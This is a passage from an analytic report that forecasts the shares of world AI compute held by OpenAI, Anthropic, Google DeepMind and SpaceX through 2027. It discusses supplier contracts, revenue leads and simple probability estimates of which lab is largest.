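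SpaceX could make a large difference to OpenAI and Anthropic's share. It plans to build 10 gigawatts in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. That would be a fifth of the world's new compute in Patel's forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost half of the 22.5 gigawatts he expects them to add if SpaceX rented all of it to them, but would have to get all 22.5 elsewhere if SpaceX kept it for Grok.

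Patel's own main doubt is about regulation. If the labs can't release their best models, their revenue per megawatt will stop growing and they will lose their advantage in bidding for compute. In August he gave the example of Astra, which OpenAI was holding back. OpenAI has since released it, so this seems less of a problem now.

### A range for December 2027

The labs' share in December 2027 depends mainly on what fraction of the compute added that year they get. At the end of 2026 they will probably be using 8 to 11 million of the 42 million H100e running worldwide, assuming OpenAI has 5 to 7 million and Anthropic 3 to 4 million.

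If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Josh You found for the period since 2024, and chips take one quarter to install, about 107 million H100e would be running worldwide at the end of 2027. About 65 million of them would be new that year.

| The two labs' part of the compute added in 2027 | Basis | Their share of running compute, December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | OpenAI's target and its estimate for Anthropic | 20–22% |
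| 33% | Slightly more than Patel's figure for 2026 | 28–30% |
| 45% | Patel's forecast for 2027 | 35–38% |

A reasonable range is therefore 20% to 38%, with a best guess of just under 30%. The low end looks less likely than the middle because it relies on an estimate for Anthropic that its later contracts have probably made out of date. The high end requires the labs to receive more compute than those contracts seem to provide, at lower prices than Anthropic has recently paid.

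The range doesn't depend much on how fast the world's compute grows, as long as the labs get the same share of the added compute. If chip sales only doubled in 2027, the best guess would hardly change. But if the labs' contracts guaranteed them a fixed number of chips, slower growth elsewhere would raise their share by about three percentage points.

The AI 2027 forecast gave OpenAI and Anthropic a combined share of 31%. That looks close to this report's best guess, but the forecast measures share against all chips produced. Measured that way, this report's best guess is 23%, with a range of 16% to 30%.

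## How much do the shares depend on which lab leads?

Dean's forecast gives OpenAI 20% of the world's compute in 2027 because he assumes that OpenAI will be the leading lab. He calls the user shares "just an illustration" of how compute would be divided in that case, and he didn't publish shares for a world where Anthropic or Google leads. A different leader would change individual labs' shares, but probably not by much before the end of 2027, because most of the chips that will be running by then are already under contract.

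### Leading in compute, revenue or capability

The leader in Dean's forecast has the most compute, the highest revenue and the best models. In reality, different labs have recently led on different measures:

| | End of 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in use | OpenAI 1.74M, DeepMind 1.58M, Anthropic 1.19M H100e | OpenAI 5–7M, Anthropic 3–4M H100e (projected for December) |
| Annualized revenue | OpenAI about $20B, Anthropic $9B | Anthropic $65B, OpenAI over $40B (August) |
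| Agentic coding | – | Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of DeepMind (May) |

Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue in the spring of 2026. In February, Epoch AI had projected that this could happen by the middle of the year. After each company reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic's grew 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. By April, according to Muppidi, a reporter at The Information, Anthropic's annualized revenue was over $30 billion, while OpenAI's had passed $25 billion at the end of February.

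The exact date Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's depends on accounting. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) points out that the two labs count some sales through cloud companies differently. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI thought its own rules would cut Anthropic's $30 billion to $22 billion, so by those rules OpenAI was still ahead in April. The same proportional cut in August would leave Anthropic with about $48 billion, more than OpenAI under either set of rules.

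Capability is harder to rank, because a lab can be ahead in coding and behind in something else. Epoch AI says the five labs with the most compute are "not necessarily the leaders in model quality". In May 2026 it thought DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, where a model writes software mostly on its own, although DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic a few months earlier. The AI Futures Project put the top US companies zero to two months apart in 2025, so a single new model can change the order.

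For a forecast of compute shares, leads in capability and revenue matter mainly as causes. They help a lab get more compute later.

### How a lead turns into chips

A better model brings in revenue, which lets the lab sign larger contracts. Those contracts let cloud companies borrow money and build data centres. Epoch AI describes this as a feedback loop, because the extra compute also helps the lab improve its next model.

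Anthropic's recent growth shows how long the loop takes. Epoch AI suggests that coding agents became good enough for much wider use around when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* reports that in December 2025 Anthropic still planned to spend only $180 billion on rented servers through 2029. Its revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand surprised the company, which scrambled to sign more contracts.

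Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so what it ordered in April 2026 should arrive between April and October 2027. That is about a year and a half to two years after the model that created the demand. If another lab took the lead in March 2027 and signed contracts a month later, most of its new chips would arrive between April and October 2028, so its share in December 2027 would come almost entirely from earlier contracts.

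Spending follows revenue with a similar delay. If Anthropic's compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, the rates that You calculated, Anthropic's annual spending will pass OpenAI's in 2028, about two years after its revenue did.

A lab that loses its lead also keeps most of its chips for a while, because it has to pay for them anyway. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, and has to pay even if it leaves the chips idle. It can end these contracts if the supplier seriously breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, but not because it has lost customers.

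These obligations could outlast several changes of leader. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in total, with only about half due before the end of 2030. Its revenue is much less certain. Growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors calculate that revenue over the following four quarters could range from $82 billion, if growth keeps slowing, to $194 billion, if it continues at the third quarter's pace.

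Anthropic's commitments for 2027 are also firmer than its later ones. About $214 billion of the total is for arrangements that can still be cancelled or that depend on a condition, such as a supplier finding the money to build. Such arrangements account for only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expects to pay in the year to September 2027. If Anthropic fell behind and lenders lost confidence in it, the capacity planned for 2028 and later would be most at risk.

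Chips that are already running can change users much faster. SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 within months of Grok falling behind, and either side can end Anthropic's leases there with 90 days' notice from early 2027. These leases should cover a little over 1 million H100e, or about 1% of the roughly 107 million that may be running worldwide at the end of 2027.

### If OpenAI leads

If OpenAI leads in 2027, most of its growth will come from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, its main suppliers in 2026. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), based on an online tracker of AI contracts, puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion. Oracle (about $300 billion) and Microsoft ($250 billion) account for three-quarters of that. The tracker counts contracts at their maximum value, so it is better evidence of who OpenAI's suppliers are than of how much they will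 deliver in 2027.

OpenAI would probably have the most compute of any lab at the end of 2027 even if it didn't regain the lead in revenue. Its internal forecast is about 12 gigawatts, while Parekh gives 9.5 gigawatts for Anthropic, up from 5 at the end of 2026. If the two labs together use just under 30% of the world's running compute, and we divide that share in proportion to their gigawatts, OpenAI gets about 16% and Anthropic 13%. If they use only 21%, the same split gives OpenAI 12% and Anthropic 9%.

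The order isn't certain, though, because the 12 is You's reading of a vaguer figure. If OpenAI meant 10, the two labs would be almost level.

### If Anthropic leads

Anthropic's growth would come mainly from Amazon and Google, which supply most of the capacity it has signed for, and from SpaceX. To match OpenAI's 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, Anthropic would need to find 2.5 gigawatts quickly, on top of its planned 9.5. SpaceX is the most obvious source because it plans to build 10 gigawatts in 2027 and doesn't need a customer before it starts. If it rented a quarter of that to Anthropic, Anthropic's share would rise from about 13% to 16%.

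Growing this quickly is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts and spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The firm expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX before its other suppliers once cheaper capacity arrives, though a company whose lead was growing might keep SpaceX and use the cheaper capacity too.

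SpaceX could also end the arrangement first. If it gave notice as soon as the contracts allow, Anthropic could lose the chips in April and May 2027. Some of the replacement capacity may not be ready by then, so Anthropic's share could fall for part of the year even if it had the best models and the highest revenue.

### If Google leads

Google wouldn't have to wait for new contracts, because it could give DeepMind more of the chips it already owns. How far this could go depends on the lab fraction. Epoch AI's central estimate of 46% gives DeepMind 35% of the half that Google Cloud uses and 57% of the internal half. If DeepMind got the entire internal half and Google kept its promises to cloud customers, the fraction would be

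50% × 35% + 50% × 100% = 67.5%

The table applies different fractions to the 3.42 million H100e that Google had running at the end of 2025:

| Lab fraction | DeepMind's compute | Share of world's running compute | What Google would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 1.58M H100e | 10% | Nothing |
| 51% | 1.74M | 11% | Move almost a quarter of its other internal compute |
| 67.5% | 2.3M | 14% | Move all of its other internal compute |
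| 90% | 3.1M | 19% | Also take back 0.77M H100e from Cloud |

At 51%, DeepMind would have had as much compute as Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI. Google could have reached that share by moving about 170,000 H100e away from advertising, maps and other services, without building anything.

Google can't realistically move all of its internal compute to DeepMind, because its advertising business depends on some of it. But it could get close over two years by giving new chips to DeepMind. If Google keeps its 21% share of the world's running compute, it would have about 23 million H100e at the end of 2027. If Cloud still gets half and Google's other internal uses stay at 0.74 million H100e, DeepMind would have about 14.7 million, or 64% of Google's total and almost 14% of the world's.

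This would be slightly less than OpenAI's possible 16%, but more than its 12% in the lower case, so Google might become the largest user without taking any chips back from cloud customers.

Dean's forecast gives DeepMind 90% of Google's compute, which would leave much less for Cloud. Google would have to break contracts with customers such as Anthropic or wait for them to expire. If DeepMind got 67.5% instead, and Google owned 18% of the world's compute as Dean forecasts, DeepMind would have about 12% of the world's compute rather than 16%.

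Google has the money to challenge Anthropic's lead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said in June that the lead "could be fleeting", particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. But Google also earns money when Anthropic does well. According to Epoch AI, some industry observers think Google became less confident in DeepMind during 2026. If Google decided that renting chips to Anthropic was more profitable than giving them to DeepMind, the lab fraction could fall, as it did at SpaceX.

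### Did OpenAI have more compute than DeepMind?

Even for the end of 2025, it isn't certain which lab had the most compute. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.25–2.19 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.01–2.55 million for DeepMind. We can estimate the chance that OpenAI was ahead by treating each lab's compute as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The middle 90% of a bell curve spans 3.29 standard deviations, so

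standard deviation = ln(top of interval ÷ bottom of interval) ÷ 3.29

This is about 0.17 for OpenAI and 0.28 for DeepMind. If the two errors are independent,

chance that OpenAI was ahead = Φ(ln(1.743 ÷ 1.583) ÷ √(0.17² + 0.28²)) ≈ Φ(0.29) ≈ 0.61

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. The chance is therefore about three in five, only a little better than a coin toss.

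The errors probably aren't fully independent, because a longer deployment lag would lower both estimates. If their correlation is 0.5, the chance rises to about 65%. It falls to about 54% if we centre each curve on its interval instead of its median, because OpenAI's median is closer to the top of its interval.

What counts as a lab's compute matters more. Epoch AI's figure for DeepMind includes the chips that run Gemini for Google Cloud's business customers, but its figure for OpenAI leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. Adding the high estimate for those Microsoft chips, 0.44 million H100e, would raise the chance that OpenAI was ahead to more than 80%.

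### The leader's share and a named lab's share

A forecast for "the leading lab" can be right even if the forecaster doesn't know which lab it will be. Take Dean's shares for 2027, 20% for OpenAI and 11% for Anthropic, and suppose that the two labs would simply swap shares if Anthropic led. The leader has 20% either way. But if OpenAI has a 60% chance of leading, its expected share is only

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 11% = 16.4%

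Using 20% as a forecast for OpenAI would ignore the chance that it falls behind.

The leader is also likely to have more compute than the central estimate for any single lab, because if OpenAI had less than Epoch AI estimates, DeepMind might still have had more. Similarly, one die averages 3.5, but the higher of two dice averages about 4.5, because a low roll on one doesn't matter if the other is high.

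If the errors in the estimates for the five labs are independent, the chance that all five were below a given level at the end of 2025 is the product of their separate chances. At 1.9 million H100e, those chances are about 69% for OpenAI, 74% for DeepMind, 98% each for Anthropic and Meta's lab, and almost 100% for SpaceXAI. Their product is about 50%, so the median estimate for the largest lab is 1.9 million H100e, 9% more than the median for OpenAI. The 90% range is roughly 1.5 to 2.6 million, or 9% to 16% of the world's running compute.

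This makes Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 look slightly less accurate. He forecast 1.6 million H100e for the leading lab, which is 8% below Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI but 16% below the estimate for whichever lab was largest. His forecast is inside the 90% range but close to the bottom.

The same effect applies to 2027. Suppose the central estimates are 16% for OpenAI, 13% for Anthropic and 10% for DeepMind, and that each could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6. The median share for whichever of the three turns out largest is then between 17% and 18%, which is higher than the central estimate for any one lab.

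### Which shares survive a change of leader?

The five labs' combined share changes little when one lab overtakes another. If SpaceX took back the chips it rents to Anthropic and used them for Grok, the combined share would stay the same, but OpenAI and Anthropic's joint share would fall by about one percentage point. Google is the main exception, because it can move chips to DeepMind from uses outside the five labs. Moving all of its other internal compute to DeepMind at the end of 2025 would have raised the combined share from 38% to 43%.

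A change of leader would have even less effect on who owns the chips in 2027. For example, SpaceX still owns Colossus 1 even though Anthropic now uses it. New orders could change the ownership shares, but most of the chips ordered would arrive after 2027.

After that, some providers depend much more than others on which lab does well. All of Oracle's roughly $300 billion of contracts in AIStockWire's tracker are with OpenAI, so Oracle would have the most trouble if OpenAI fell behind and couldn't pay. Microsoft also depends mostly on OpenAI, though Anthropic owes it at least $44.9 billion.

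Amazon is better protected against a change in which lab leads, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both large customers. The tracker lists $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two labs. If Anthropic accounts for only its $110 billion minimum, OpenAI accounts for the other $138 billion. Google can rent its chips to Anthropic or use them for DeepMind, so its ownership share depends less on which of those two labs is ahead than on whether the AI industry keeps earning enough to pay for more chips.
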